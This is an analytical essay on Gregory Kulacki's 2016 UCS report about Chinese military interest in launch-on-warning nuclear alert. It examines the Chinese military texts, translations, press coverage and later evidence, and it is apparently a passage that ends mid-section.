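# The Union of Concerned Scientists' 2016 report on China's nuclear alert status and launch on warning

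## What the 2016 report argued

*China's Military Calls for Putting Its Nuclear Forces on Alert* (2016) is a short report by Gregory Kulacki, who managed the China project of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American science advocacy group. Kulacki concluded from Chinese military texts that some officers wanted to be able to fire the country's nuclear missiles on warning of an attack, before it landed. China had never kept its weapons that ready. He attributed the officers' interest largely to American weapons and policy, so he thought the United States could still prevent the change.

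UCS was already campaigning against the same practice in the United States. In an April 2015 press release, *U.S. Science Group Urges President Obama*, it asked Barack Obama to take 450 land-based missiles off "hair-trigger" alert and cited more than 20,000 letters to the White House in support. Kulacki brought the China argument into that campaign in *NPT Brief*, a UCS post on the Non-Proliferation Treaty talks, where he described possible Chinese imitation as "a new and unanticipated cost" of American alert levels. So at least one of his recommendations to Washington predated the report. The recommendation may still be right, but its earlier origin is a reason to check how much of the argument depends on the Chinese evidence.

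### Alert status and China's posture

Alert status is how quickly a country can launch a nuclear weapon once the order comes. Weapons on high alert, or hair-trigger alert, can be launched within minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), a companion to Kulacki's report, estimated that the United States and Russia each had roughly 900 missile warheads on high alert. American land-based missiles could leave their silos within a couple of minutes of a presidential decision.

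That readiness exists only to allow launch on warning, which means firing missiles after radars or satellites report an incoming attack but before it lands. The US government prefers the term "launch under attack", which implies greater certainty that the attack is real. UCS calls the term misleading because nobody can be certain of that until a nuclear warhead explodes.

A country can do without the option of launching on warning if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike and remain usable. Submarines at sea have this survivability, while missiles in silos at known locations mostly don't. China based its policy on survivability and on no first use, its pledge since 1964 never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. A government that intends only to retaliate, and is willing to wait before doing so, has little need for early-warning satellites.

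Kulacki estimated that China had well under 300 warheads and stored them apart from their missiles. China would have had no deployed nuclear weapons under the counting rules of New START, the 2010 arms treaty between the United States and Russia.

### Why officers might want a faster force

Kulacki begins his explanation with Mao Zedong and Zhou Enlai. The United States threatened China with nuclear attack during the Korean War, and Chinese historians hold that these threats led to the decision to build the bomb. Neither leader thought nuclear weapons could win a battle, but both thought no American president would accept even a small chance of losing a few cities. The arsenal could therefore be small and slow, provided Washington could never be sure of destroying all of it. China put its effort into tunnels, and later into mobile missiles and submarines, and made no visible preparations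 for an early-warning system.

Low alert also had a diplomatic purpose. The newly independent, non-aligned states had urged China not to build the bomb at all, and China wanted their votes to enter the United Nations. Restraint set China apart from the two superpowers. Kulacki thinks this motive has largely lapsed, although Beijing still pays attention to foreign opinion. The case for low alert therefore depends mostly on survivability, which the military authors had begun to doubt.

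His main source for those doubts is the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a standard text by scholars at the Academy of Military Science, a research centre under China's highest military authority. The scholars worried about American missile defences in East Asia and about "rapid global strike", a plan for long-range conventional weapons that could hit Chinese missiles. *The Risk of Nuclear War with China* (Kulacki 2016), a follow-up from May, describes how these threats combine. Better surveillance would find the launchers, and conventional precision weapons would destroy them without an American president having to decide to use nuclear weapons first. Missile defences would then intercept missiles that survived the strike.

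On this account the defences needn't be very good, because they would face only the missiles that survived a first strike. In a Defense One op-ed, *China's Military Wants to Put Its Nukes on a Hair Trigger* (2016), Kulacki wrote that Chinese engineers knew the American system was not ready, but the strategists could not believe that Washington would spend so much on something that couldn't work.

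American diplomacy made the worry worse. US officials declined to acknowledge that the United States and China were mutually vulnerable, meaning that neither could prevent the other's nuclear retaliation. Chinese scholars inferred that the United States thought it could escape retaliation. UCS itself gives a less sinister explanation. Japan has doubted whether the United States would answer a nuclear attack on Japan if doing so exposed American cities, and openly admitting that China can hit those cities feeds the doubt. Some officials also feared that Beijing would read the admission as appeasement. The refusal is therefore weaker evidence of American intentions than the Chinese scholars took it to be. This doesn't undermine Kulacki's argument, since even a mistaken inference can affect Chinese policy.

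Building more weapons is the obvious way to make an arsenal less vulnerable, but the Academy's authors expected growing foreign pressure against doing so as other countries negotiated reductions. Kulacki suggests that this expected pressure "may explain" why they favoured early warning and rapid response. This is the most speculative step in his argument, and he presents it as a guess about motive, based on two passages in the same book.

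Kulacki then predicted that in the near future, quite possibly while the government was drafting its next five-year plan, military leaders "may ask" President Xi Jinping to consider raising the alert level. He acknowledged that Chinese military publications don't always reflect government policy, and that technical experts close to the weapons programme had told UCS they saw no need for such a change. He also limited his causal claim by calling US nuclear policy the most prominent *external* factor, which leaves open how much it mattered relative to domestic ones.

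### An invented example

An example with made-up numbers shows why launching early is attractive. Suppose China has 60 long-range missiles with one warhead each. If a first strike destroys 90 percent of them and missile defences stop half of the remaining six, three warheads arrive. If China instead launches all 60 while the attack is still in flight, and the defences again stop half, 30 arrive.

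In general, the number that arrive is

N × (1 − d) × (1 − m)

where N is the number of missiles, d the share that the first strike destroys and m the share that defences intercept. Launch on warning sets d to zero, at least if every missile gets away in time. To land 30 warheads while still waiting out the attack, this imaginary China would need 600 missiles, which is the kind of build-up the textbook's authors expected foreign governments to resist. Abolishing American missile defence would raise the result only from 3 to 6. Hiding the launchers better would do more: if the first strike destroyed half of them, 15 warheads would arrive.

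The figure of 30 is probably too low, since a defender has a limited number of interceptors, and sixty missiles would strain that supply far more than six. The larger question is why three warheads wouldn't be enough. Mao would have said they were. The case for launch on warning also assumes that an American president might risk being hit by three warheads, perhaps hoping that none would get through, but would never risk thirty. Kulacki grants that the requirements for credible retaliation are subjective.

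### The cost of a false alarm

Launching on warning can save missiles that an attack would destroy, but it leaves a country less time to check the warning. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and the Union of Concerned Scientists estimated that an American president would have at most 12 of those minutes to decide. Chinese leaders would have at most about 15 minutes, according to a 2015 analysis from the Carnegie Endowment.

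On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning satellite reported five American missiles on their way. Earlier that month the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, killing nearly 300 people, and tension was high. The satellite seemed to be working properly, so procedure required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack. He told his commanders that it was a false alarm before he knew that to be true. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with five missiles, and, as Physics Today recounts, he also distrusted the satellite system. Sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds had fooled the sensors. (The Future of Life Institute's *The Increasing Risk of Nuclear War*, an article that publicised Kulacki's report, misdates the incident to 1980.)

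UCS concedes that a mistaken launch requires several things to go wrong, that in most past incidents only one or two did, and that the absence of any mistaken launch so far suggests the probability is small. Kulacki is concerned about China in particular because false alarms are most common in the first years of a warning system, and any Chinese system would be new.

He also described a war in which American conventional missiles are already hitting China while satellites and command networks fail. A warning of incoming missiles would then be correct, but China could be wrong about whether they carried nuclear warheads. Petrov's rule of thumb, that no one would start an all-out nuclear war with only a handful of missiles, helps much less in this case, because a handful of missiles is an ordinary conventional strike and could also be the limited nuclear strike that Chinese planners might fear.

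If China answered such a strike with nuclear weapons, it would break its no-first-use pledge while believing it had kept it. The textbook supports the pledge and describes launching only after confirming a nuclear attack. Kulacki compares this with the American phrase "launch under attack". He points out that neither country explains how it would confirm a nuclear attack or whether confirmation is possible.

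### Five recommendations to Washington

Kulacki asked the United States to acknowledge mutual vulnerability with China. Advocates of higher alert believed that Washington was seeking invulnerability, and the acknowledgement would weaken their case. It would not require giving up any weapons, but it would strain relations with allies, as Japan's doubts illustrate. Kulacki later cited former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft and former defence secretary William Perry as apparently willing to make the acknowledgement, on the view that mutual vulnerability was a fact to manage and no longer a choice.

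He also wanted the United States to reject rapid-launch options and take its missiles off high alert, known as de-alerting. Chinese strategists could ask why China should hold back when the United States and Russia did not. American de-alerting would remove that excuse and make it diplomatically harder for China to put its own missiles on high alert. The Obama administration's main objection was that in a crisis both sides might race to put their missiles back on alert. UCS replied that a war plan with no rapid-launch option gives nobody a reason to re-alert, and that American submarines could retaliate in any case. This is a fair reply for the United States, but it may not persuade Chinese officers. They could agree that a country with invulnerable submarines can wait, and point out that their own submarine force was still in development.

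The report's third proposal was that the United States declare a "sole purpose" doctrine, under which American nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack and, if necessary, to respond to it. This would address the fear of a disarming nuclear first strike, but not the other fear described in the textbook, because a conventional strike on Chinese missiles would not violate the doctrine. The Obama administration had considered and rejected a no-first-use policy, keeping "a narrow range of contingencies" in which it might use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack.

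Washington had repeatedly told Beijing that its missile defences were not directed at China's forces, but Beijing remained worried about what the systems could do. Kulacki therefore proposed talks on credible limits and on confidence-building measures. On new conventional weapons, the most troublesome of which were prompt global strike and anti-satellite systems, he asked only that the two governments open discussions, bilaterally and with others, to ease the anxieties behind the interest in launch on warning.

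The proposals are oddly weighted when compared with the invented example. Limits on missile defence would lower m, which would raise the result from 3 to at most 6. The 90 percent that China loses on the ground matters most, but conventional strike weapons, one of the two threats behind that loss, fall under the least demanding recommendation.

### Reception in 2016

UCS dated its web page for *China's Military Calls for Putting Its Nuclear Forces on Alert* 9 December 2015, but the report is dated January 2016, and coverage began in February. The title's "calls for" is stronger than the text's "may ask" because it describes a request that has already been made.

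Some outlets kept the qualifier "may." Joshua Philipp's February article for the Epoch Times was titled *China May Put Its Nuclear Forces on 'Hair-Trigger Alert'*, and the Future of Life Institute wrote that military leaders "may also soon call for" high alert. An EcoWatch article left the qualifier out, stating at the start that China's military "wants" its arsenal on hair-trigger alert, and The Real News Network opened an interview with Larry Wilkerson, a former chief of staff to Colin Powell, in nearly the same words. An article in Foreign Policy In Focus strengthened the causal claim instead, concluding that the United States "has only itself to blame." It also presented ending rapid-launch options as the most important of the five recommendations, though Kulacki had listed it second and had not ranked them.

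Kulacki's own popular writing overstated the report's findings as much as the press coverage did. His Defense One op-ed appeared on 31 March, as Xi arrived in Washington for Obama's last Nuclear Security Summit. The headline used the word "wants", and the text stated that the Chinese military "is asking" to put its missiles on hair-trigger alert. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, repeated both in its news listing. An earlier Huffington Post article under Kulacki's name had referred to "Xi's interest" in a higher state of alert, which attributes the idea to the president himself. The January report documents no request to Xi and gives no indication of what he thought of the idea.

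Searches in English and Chinese found no official Chinese reply to the report. The closest statement came on 1 January 2016, before the coverage began, when the defence ministry spokesman Yang Yujun told reporters that China's nuclear policy and strategy had not changed. According to Xinhua's *China's nuclear policy, strategy consistent* (2016), he was answering a question about the new Rocket Force, the renamed branch that operates China's land-based nuclear missiles.

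## Evidence from Chinese military texts

Kulacki relied on four Chinese texts to support the claim that officers wanted a faster force. Only one, the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, describes launching missiles before an attack lands. The other three are a newspaper article by two missile commanders, an air force book on strategy, and a study from China's nuclear weapons laboratory.

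### The commanders' article

On 5 December 2012, three weeks after taking over the party and the military, Xi Jinping visited the Second Artillery, as the Rocket Force was then called. According to a first-hand account later posted online by the defence ministry, Xi told the force that China's view of nuclear weapons and its nuclear policy had not changed. Eight days after the visit, the force's commander, Wei Fenghe, and its political commissar, Zhang Haiyang, wrote about it in the *People's Daily*. They ended a paragraph on strategic threats by urging the troops to "maintain a high alert level throughout the execution of the mission". Kulacki reports that the phrase surprised Chinese nuclear specialists, who wondered whether the two men were attributing to Xi something he had not said.

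Wei and Zhang commanded the missiles, so they outrank everyone else Kulacki quotes. But in the quoted sentence they are urging troops to stay alert, as commanders commonly do. They don't mention sensors or launching before impact. The Second Artillery also operated conventional missiles, so the "mission" may not have been nuclear.

James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment noticed that Xi had not mentioned no first use in the same speech, and counted this among several signs that China might be dropping the pledge. Cheng (2025) recounts the episode in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, a paper for a research centre at the American weapons laboratory in Livermore, and concludes that such small changes of language probably meant little, since the doctrine stayed the same. Observers therefore read the speech as a sign of continuity, a hint of higher alert or a reason to worry about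 no first use, and none of these readings should carry much weight alone.

### The launch passage, clause by clause

The textbook is better evidence. The Academy of Military Science's strategy department wrote it. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, say this department develops China's military doctrine, and they call the book authoritative, though not an official statement of strategy. Kulacki (2015), in *The Chinese Military Updates China's Nuclear Strategy*, argued that it was more candid than a government white paper because its 35 authors were teaching Chinese officers and had no diplomatic purpose. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' blog post *Chinese Military Strategy*, the book took 18 months to write, and a Chinese general who had worked on earlier editions called this one more "forward-looking". It may well, therefore, discuss options that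 China doesn't have yet.

The launch passage, on page 175, is two sentences long. The first states that China can quickly launch a nuclear counterstrike after confirming that an enemy has fired nuclear missiles at it, but before the warheads arrive. The second adds that this fits the no-first-use policy and would save missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Chinese Military Updates Chinese Nuclear Strategy* (2015) prints the Chinese original beside the English.

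"When conditions are prepared" translates *tiaojian jubei*, which means that the requirements are in place. The text doesn't list the requirements, but they would have to include sensors able to detect a launch and missiles able to leave within minutes. At the time, China had no strategic warning system and stored its warheads separately from its missiles. The same expression appears two pages later, in a passage on arms control warning against acting hastily while conditions are not in place. The natural reading is that China could not yet do what the passage on launch describes.

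The phrase "and when necessary" adds a second requirement, so even a China with all the equipment would not launch on warning as a matter of course. Cunningham and Fravel read the passage alongside the surrounding text, in which the first priority is to stop an enemy from locating the launchers. In their reading, launching on warning is the fallback for when concealment and mobility have failed. The passage does not specify how to judge whether a launch is necessary.

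*"Can"* translates the character *ke*, which covers both ability and permission. The opening clause acknowledges that the ability may be missing, so *ke* more likely means that Chinese doctrine would permit this. The authors use a different word, *ying* ("should"), when they recommend how to develop the nuclear forces on page 148, but they do not use it here. The translator added the "we" in "we can", because the Chinese sentence has no subject.

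"Confirming" is weaker than the original Chinese, *queshi panming*, which means something like "having definitely established". *Nuclear Policy Issues in the 2013 Edition*, an analysis in the Jamestown Foundation's China Brief, translates it as "clearly determined", and a US Air Force institute's version, which Cheng quotes, has "truly ascertaining". China must establish that the enemy has already launched, that the missiles are nuclear, and that they are aimed at China. As written, this is a stricter standard than the label "launch on warning" suggests.

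Kulacki's translation also makes a small omission in the second sentence. In the original, early launch would avoid "greater" losses (*geng da*), which Kulacki translates as "great losses". The comparative may be just a turn of phrase. It may also mean that the authors pictured a force already losing missiles in an ongoing war, which would be about the worst conditions for definitely establishing anything.

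Other parts of the book limit what can be concluded from the passage. On the same page, the authors explain that timing matters less when striking cities, which is how they expect China to retaliate, than when striking military targets. They therefore see no advantage in hitting the enemy sooner, and the only benefit they claim for launching early is saving the missiles. They also want retaliation to be limited, with weapons held back for later strikes, which is hard to reconcile with launching all the silo-based missiles on warning.

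On page 173, the 2013 text recommends keeping opponents guessing about the timing of Chinese retaliation and says that letting different people say different things can sometimes deter better than a single voice. That advice would produce sentences like the one saying that China "can" launch early. According to Cheng, Kulacki had argued that threatening language in a 2004 Second Artillery manual might be a bluff, but he didn't treat the 2013 passage with the same skepticism. The text's readers are Chinese officers, which makes a bluff less likely but doesn't rule it out.

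### What the 2016 report cut

Kulacki's March 2015 paper quotes both sentences of the launch passage, but his January 2016 report quotes only the first. Readers of the later report learn that the Chinese authors support no first use and that the military has a "rhetorical" way around the apparent conflict, but not that the authors explicitly said early launch was compatible with the pledge. The omission matters because officers who think an option already fits existing policy are not necessarily asking for the policy to change. The cut doesn't look slanted, though, since it also removed the authors' remark about saving missiles, which would have helped Kulacki's case.

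A cut in the other important quotation did help the case. In the 2016 version of the page 148 passage, development of the nuclear forces "should be centered on" better information technology, stronger command and control, and "strategic early warning and rapid response capability". The quotation stops there. In the Chinese original, only information technology is the centre, and early warning is one item in a list that continues with penetrating defences, protection, survival, rapid response again, and mobility. (The March 2015 paper quotes the list but omits early warning, apparently by accident.) The Chinese passage does recommend building an early-warning capability, but as one improvement among several.

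UCS also summarized the passage less carefully than it translated it. *China's Nuclear Weapons Strategy* (2015), the UCS web page for the March paper, states that the Chinese army "plans to implement some version of hair-trigger alert". The paper refers to "the shift to a launch-on-warning posture" as though it were under way, though it concedes that China might continue to store warheads separately. The passage has no equivalent of "plans" or "shift".

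### Can China launch on warning and keep its pledge?

Kulacki cites the 2015 annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, for the objection that high alert would undermine no first use. The objection is too broad, because China can keep missiles on alert without launching them early. It applies only if China fires them before a nuclear weapon has exploded.

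Whether launching on warning would be first use depends on when use begins. The textbook says on page 172 that China uses nuclear weapons only after an enemy "uses nuclear weapons against us". If the enemy's use begins at launch, a Chinese missile fired ten minutes later is second use. The textbook evidently takes this view. So, by Cheng's account, do engineers at the Rocket Force's own university, who define an early warning counterstrike (*yujing fanji*, the Chinese term closest to launch on warning) as a response to an enemy's first strike. Fu Cong disagreed when he headed arms control at the foreign ministry, saying that launch on warning would violate the no-first-use pledge and that every nuclear-armed state should give it up. Chinese experts interviewed in 2014 by China Brief and by Cunningham and Fravel had already raised the same objection. One of them told Cunningham and Fravel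 that the textbook passage was not widely accepted in China.

Even under the Academy's definition, a false alarm or a conventional strike could lead China to break its pledge without knowing it. A country that waits for a nuclear explosion before retaliating almost never runs this risk.

This is why the word "confirming" matters so much. Kulacki's comparison with the American term "launch under attack" is only partly apt, because the United States has never pledged not to strike first and so could not break such a pledge by mistake.

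To confirm a nuclear attack, China must establish that missiles are coming and then that they are nuclear. Cheng notes that China could copy the American practice of requiring different kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radars, to agree. That would catch many false alarms, including one like Petrov's, but it would do little to establish whether the missiles were nuclear, because neither kind of sensor can detect what a warhead contains. A Chinese specialist told Cunningham and Fravel that China would not know whether an attack was nuclear until it landed, and that warning sensors based only on Chinese territory would in any case leave very little time.

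The United States puts only nuclear warheads on its land-based intercontinental missiles, so a mass launch from American silos could be identified as nuclear without further evidence. But the "rapid global strike" plan would have weakened that inference. Hooda (2020) points out in *Launch-On-Warning and China's Nuclear Posture*, a paper for the Institute of Chinese Studies in Delhi, that the plan called for delivering conventional weapons with types of missile and aircraft traditionally associated with nuclear ones. The plan gave the authors a reason for launching early, but it would also have made their condition for launching harder to meet. They do not discuss this problem, false alarms or any other risk of the option, an omission that China Brief described as disturbing.

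### An air force book and a weapons scholar

Kulacki's third text is a 2014 book on air force strategy by an author he cites as Zhu, with a chapter on how China might build a strategic warning system. Zhu wrote that there were plans to launch experimental early-warning satellites. The book is the most concrete of the four sources, and because it was for internal military use, it can't easily be explained as a signal to foreigners. It is weaker evidence about nuclear launch policy, because the air force did not operate China's nuclear missiles and had its own reasons to want warning of incoming ones. Kulacki grants that missile defence would need some of the same sensors. Zhu's chapter shows that part of the military wanted the sensors, but not how China would respond to a warning.

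Oddly, Kulacki doesn't cite the most official text available to him, the Chinese government's 2015 defence white paper. In it, the government said that it would improve "strategic early warning", command and control, missile penetration, rapid reaction and survivability. This is nearly the same list as on page 148 of the textbook, but stated as government policy. Citing it would have been a good answer to the complaint that he was relying on scholars. The white paper does not mention launching before impact, however, and Cunningham and Fravel, who quote it, thought it unclear what sort of warning China would pursue.

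The remaining source is *Strategic Choice in the Nuclear Age* (2013) by Sun Xiangli, an arms control expert at the laboratory complex that designs China's nuclear weapons. Sun described a few articles in military periodicals about using nuclear weapons to fight and win a limited war, and blamed them on the influence of American "war-fighting" ideas on what Sun called a small number of officers and scholars. Kulacki quotes this to show that advocates of a larger nuclear role were learning from the United States. Sun's account is useful evidence of that influence, particularly because it comes from someone inside the weapons establishment. But Sun was writing about nuclear war-fighting, which the 2013 textbook rejects, not launch on warning. Sun was also criticising these writers and might have understated their number to diminish them, but had no other reason to do so.

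### How other analysts read the textbook

China Brief found no major change in nuclear policy or strategy in the 2013 edition, but it listed the launch passage as new since the previous edition and described it as a discussion of the "possibility" of launch on warning. Hooda took a similar view five years later, writing that the passage did not indicate a change of posture but showed that people in China were discussing launch on warning as a viable option.

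Cunningham and Fravel had the broadest evidence. They read more than sixty articles from a journal of the Academy of Military Science and interviewed military and civilian experts in Beijing, although they could not reach planners in the Second Artillery. They class launch on warning as a first-use posture, in contrast to "assured retaliation", the strategy of keeping enough weapons to retaliate after absorbing a first strike. They predicted that China would keep assured retaliation because its leaders still believed that nuclear weapons were useful only for deterring nuclear attack and coercion. They reported that the debate over launch on warning was still unsettled. Their forecast is somewhat hard to judge because, under their classification, adopting launch on warning would prove it wrong, yet they also list the debate over launch on warning among the ways China was hedging within its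 existing strategy.

Cunningham and Fravel expected China to build more missiles, and their reading of the textbook weakens Kulacki's argument. He had suggested that foreign pressure against a larger arsenal might explain why the textbook "instead" promoted early warning and other improvements. Yet on page 233, in a passage that Cunningham and Fravel translate, the textbook calls increasing the number of intercontinental missiles "a key way" to strengthen China's counterattack. It also recommends multiple warheads and faster mobile launchers. The textbook raises concerns about foreign pressure but still favors more missiles, which leaves little support for Kulacki's explanation of its interest in early warning.

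### The 2017 and 2020 editions

China's National Defense University, not the Academy, published the two later books titled *The Science of Military Strategy*, in 2017 and 2020. China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* describes the series as core reading for senior officers. Cheng attributes the 2020 edition to the Academy and so treats the absence of the launch passage as a deletion. She infers that China wanted readiness without committing itself to launching before impact. But different people wrote the 2020 book, so the absence of the passage is much weaker evidence of China's intentions than she suggests.

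It is safer to compare the two university editions with each other. According to Cheng, a US Air Force institute's comparison found that the 2020 edition quotes Xi more and drops earlier references to limits on China's nuclear forces. China Brief's list of the main additions, which includes wartime political work and joint logistics, does not include nuclear alert.

However, the 2020 edition states that the strategic missile force "maintains a relatively high alert state at ordinary times" and can launch fairly soon after receiving an order. The ability to launch quickly after an order would also help a force that intended to wait out an attack, but the passage describes high alert as the normal peacetime condition. This is closer to the claim in the title of Kulacki's report than anything he was able to quote in 2016.

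Cheng found papers from 2016 to 2020 in which engineers at the Rocket Force's university treated early warning counterstrike as a practical problem. They were working out how to measure the effectiveness of such a system and the contribution of each piece of equipment. Engineers can study an option without their government adopting it, but this work is much stronger evidence than a statement that China can carry out such a counterstrike.

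### Did the military "call for" it?

Cheng repeats Kulacki's caution that military texts may not reflect government policy, but adds that Beijing restricts what people may publish about nuclear weapons, so the appearance of an idea in print suggests that the leadership can at least tolerate it. Both points are about the leadership, while the claim in the report's title is about the military.

The textbook says that China should build early warning and rapid response. It says only that China could launch on warning under certain conditions, and the passages Kulacki quotes do not propose putting warheads on missiles in peacetime. China could build the equipment and still keep its warheads in storage, mating them to missiles only in a crisis. Hooda thought in 2020 that China might already be keeping launch on warning in reserve as a wartime option of this kind. Kulacki's report says the new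 edition "suggested" that China's forces "could move towards" launch on warning, which is fair to the evidence he had, but the report's title is not.

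## Evidence from Chinese strategists and scientists

Besides texts, Kulacki drew on conversations between UCS and Chinese technical analysts from leading universities and from institutions connected to the nuclear weapons programme. In a part of the 2016 report headed "Other Views", he wrote that the analysts shared many of the military's worries about American technology but did not think China's leaders needed to make a large change in nuclear posture, such as a move to launch on warning. He did not name the analysts or say how many there were. According to his reference list, UCS held the interviews in Washington on 24 March and 26 September 2015.

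Three technically trained Chinese specialists, who were probably among the interviewees, also spoke on a panel at a Carnegie Endowment conference on 24 March. In a blog post the following week, *Why is China Modernizing Its Nuclear Arsenal?*, Kulacki (2015) reports that the three did not discuss launch on warning publicly, but said in private that it was unlikely because China could not make the necessary technical upgrades any time soon.

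This argument differs from the one in the report. An expert who thinks China doesn't need the option can still think so after the satellites are in orbit, but the objection that China can't manage it yet will no longer apply once China can. The specialists may have held both views, and UCS may have met other people in September. Still, by giving only the "no need" argument, the 2016 report made the technical experts sound more firmly opposed than the blog post had.

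One obstacle, according to a former missile designer, was that China's missiles were not designed to stay on alert. Kulacki recounted the designer's comment, made in answer to a question earlier that week, in remarks at the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference on 14 May 2015 that the Union of Concerned Scientists published. Kulacki added that replacing the missiles would be prohibitively expensive, but did not make clear whose estimate this was. The designer may have been Wu Riqiang, a former missile engineer from the March panel, who had spoken in Washington on 11 May with Xu Weidi and Li Bin at a Carnegie event, *Chinese Thinking on Nuclear Weapons* (2015). In December 2017 Kulacki again cited a missile engineer on the same point, who may or may not be the same person. A designer is a good source on what the existing missiles could do, but not on what the next ones would do or how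 much the leadership would pay for them.

### Whose advice the leaders took

The scientists' views mattered because China's leaders went to them and to the programme's engineers for strategic advice. According to histories of the weapons programme, the military built the facilities, managed the staff, and guarded and operated the weapons, but did not work out how many China needed or when to use them. The leaders consulted the scientists and engineers about the nuclear test ban, a moratorium on producing fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium in warheads), and how to respond when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Kulacki concluded that the decision on alert levels would depend partly on whether Xi's leadership gave more weight to the laboratories or to the military.

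These precedents don't fit the case perfectly. Weapons scientists have obvious authority on testing and plutonium, but missile readiness is close to the military's traditional job of operating the missiles. The officers might therefore have had more say on alert levels even under the old arrangement.

In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), Tong Zhao, a Carnegie Endowment researcher formerly based in Beijing, writes that China's early weapons scientists had direct access to the leaders and that many senior ones favoured restraint, partly because they had met their Western counterparts. Under Xi, the scientists' influence seems to have fallen while the military's has risen. Around 2016 there was a modest debate about whether to expand the arsenal, but Xi's personal interest in a stronger one made it irrelevant. When senior civilian experts expressed doubts about building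 large numbers of missile silos, the military view prevailed and the experts went quiet.

Kulacki asked the right question, and the answer seems to have been the military. Zhao describes disputes about the size and type of the force, not its alert level, but there is little reason to think that scientists who lost those disputes would have won one about alert level.

### Kulacki's changing reading

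Kulacki's view of what the textbook's launch passage meant varied a good deal during 2015. In the March white paper, Kulacki wrote that the military "plans" to launch on warning "if necessary". *China's Nuclear Forces Feeling U.S. Pressure* (Kulacki 2015), dated 20 March, went further, stating that military planners "intend" to acquire early-warning systems for this purpose and that there was already "a Chinese decision" to rely on them. By 1 April, a week after the conference panel, Kulacki's view was that China "may be considering" a higher alert level.

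Kulacki put his reading most carefully in his May remarks, when he said the passage was best read as "an aspirational goal or a suggestion" for the party leadership to consider. He pointed out that China lacked the sensors and showed no sign of training its missile forces for prompt launch. RAND analysts read the book similarly, writing that it had "raised the possibility" of a change as early warning improved. But by the winter, the web page for Kulacki's report stated that "pressure is building", and the report's title described the military as calling for the change.

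His milder readings came after he talked to Chinese specialists, who may have persuaded him, though he doesn't say so. His return to stronger language is harder to justify. The September interviews, as he reports them, supported the milder readings, and nothing he cites from the intervening months shows officers asking for anything. He may have used the stronger language only because a title has to attract readers.

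### The 2017 conversation with the authors

In late November 2017 Kulacki met some of the textbook's authors. His Union of Concerned Scientists blog post describes a lively discussion, mostly among the authors. They told him that by writing that China "can" launch on warning, they meant that, in their view, China could launch before losing its missiles and still keep its no-first-use pledge. They said they were not claiming that China had the technical ability to do this or announcing that it intended to. They explained that the Academy does not assess technical capabilities or announce policy, and that their intended readers in the defence establishment and the political leadership would have understood this.

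The explanation fits the Chinese wording, which already suggested permission. The authors also said they hadn't considered how foreigners would react. This is some evidence that the passage wasn't a bluff, though not strong, since they would presumably say the same if they had been bluffing. By 2017 the passage had also attracted enough attention abroad to give them a reason to play it down.

Kulacki wrote that the conversation confirmed the original UCS report as accurate, but it confirmed only part of the report. The authors confirmed that military scholars were discussing the option and that they regarded it as compatible with no first use. They did not confirm the report's statement that Chinese military analysts "are proposing to put China's nuclear forces on high alert", and what they said contradicts the "plans" of March 2015. The report's title has the least support, because if the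 authors were only explaining what existing policy allowed, they were not calling for anything in that passage.

Kulacki's view has some support. The authors described the book as an assessment for the leadership to consider, and people seldom establish that an option is permissible unless somebody is interested in using it. The book also recommends building early warning. The word Kulacki used in May 2015, "suggestion", still seems about right.

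### How far to trust the experts

The UCS campaign against keeping American nuclear weapons on high alert is a reason for caution about how Kulacki reported his conversations. But he had little motive to exaggerate the technical analysts' testimony, because it makes his headline less alarming. The one possible motive is that the testimony also made the change in China's alert status look preventable.

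Chinese experts also raised objections to launch on warning with other foreign researchers in 2014, and Tong Zhao did so under his own name in comments on a Carnegie Endowment (2015) page. Zhao argued that no leader should want to decide whether to launch under such time pressure. Besides the problem of identifying warheads, China might not know whether an attack was aimed at its nuclear missiles or at other military targets next to them.

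There is therefore little doubt that Chinese opposition to launch on warning existed, but it is less clear how common it was. The Chinese experts whom an American advocacy group can meet in Washington are largely those who attend arms control events there. If contact with Westerners encouraged restraint among the scientists, as Zhao believes, this group probably favored restraint more than their colleagues who stayed in China.

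A bigger problem is that the experts may not have known what the leaders intended. In 2017 Chinese nuclear weapons experts told Kulacki that a much larger arsenal would take a long time and require new plutonium and perhaps new nuclear tests. It would be expensive, and the diplomatic damage would be even greater. *China's Nuclear Force* (Kulacki 2018), published two months later, described a programme of incremental improvements that did not include making more fissile material. Kulacki calculated that China could build between 380 and 880 warheads in total from an estimated 2.9 ± 0.6 tons of plutonium, assuming 4 to 6 kilograms per warhead.

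The plutonium estimate came from the fissile-material specialist Hui Zhang. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) gives a current estimate of 620 warheads, within Kulacki's range, and calls fissile material a weaker constraint than people often assume. The arithmetic has held up reasonably well, but growth has been faster than expected.

Most Chinese experts seem to have been just as surprised. Zhao says that shortly before foreign researchers revealed the new silo fields, senior specialists, including leading military experts, were arguing that China's deterrent was still largely credible. Many experts learned of the expansion from those researchers, and a number of general security experts dismissed the news as Western disinformation. Semafor reported in May 2026 that Zhao believes many top officials are uninformed about the strategy too.

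Zhang dates the decision on the scale of the new force to Xi's military reforms of 2015–16. If that is right, the leadership was settling on a much larger arsenal at about the time the technical analysts were telling UCS that China needed no large change. The analysts were probably sincere, but their testimony, though good evidence of what scientists were advising, is a poor guide to what China was going to do.

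### The dispute over China's motives

Zhang and Zhao disagree about why the leadership chose a larger force. Both are explaining the whole buildup, and launch on warning is one part of it, so their arguments bear only indirectly on Kulacki's causal claim.

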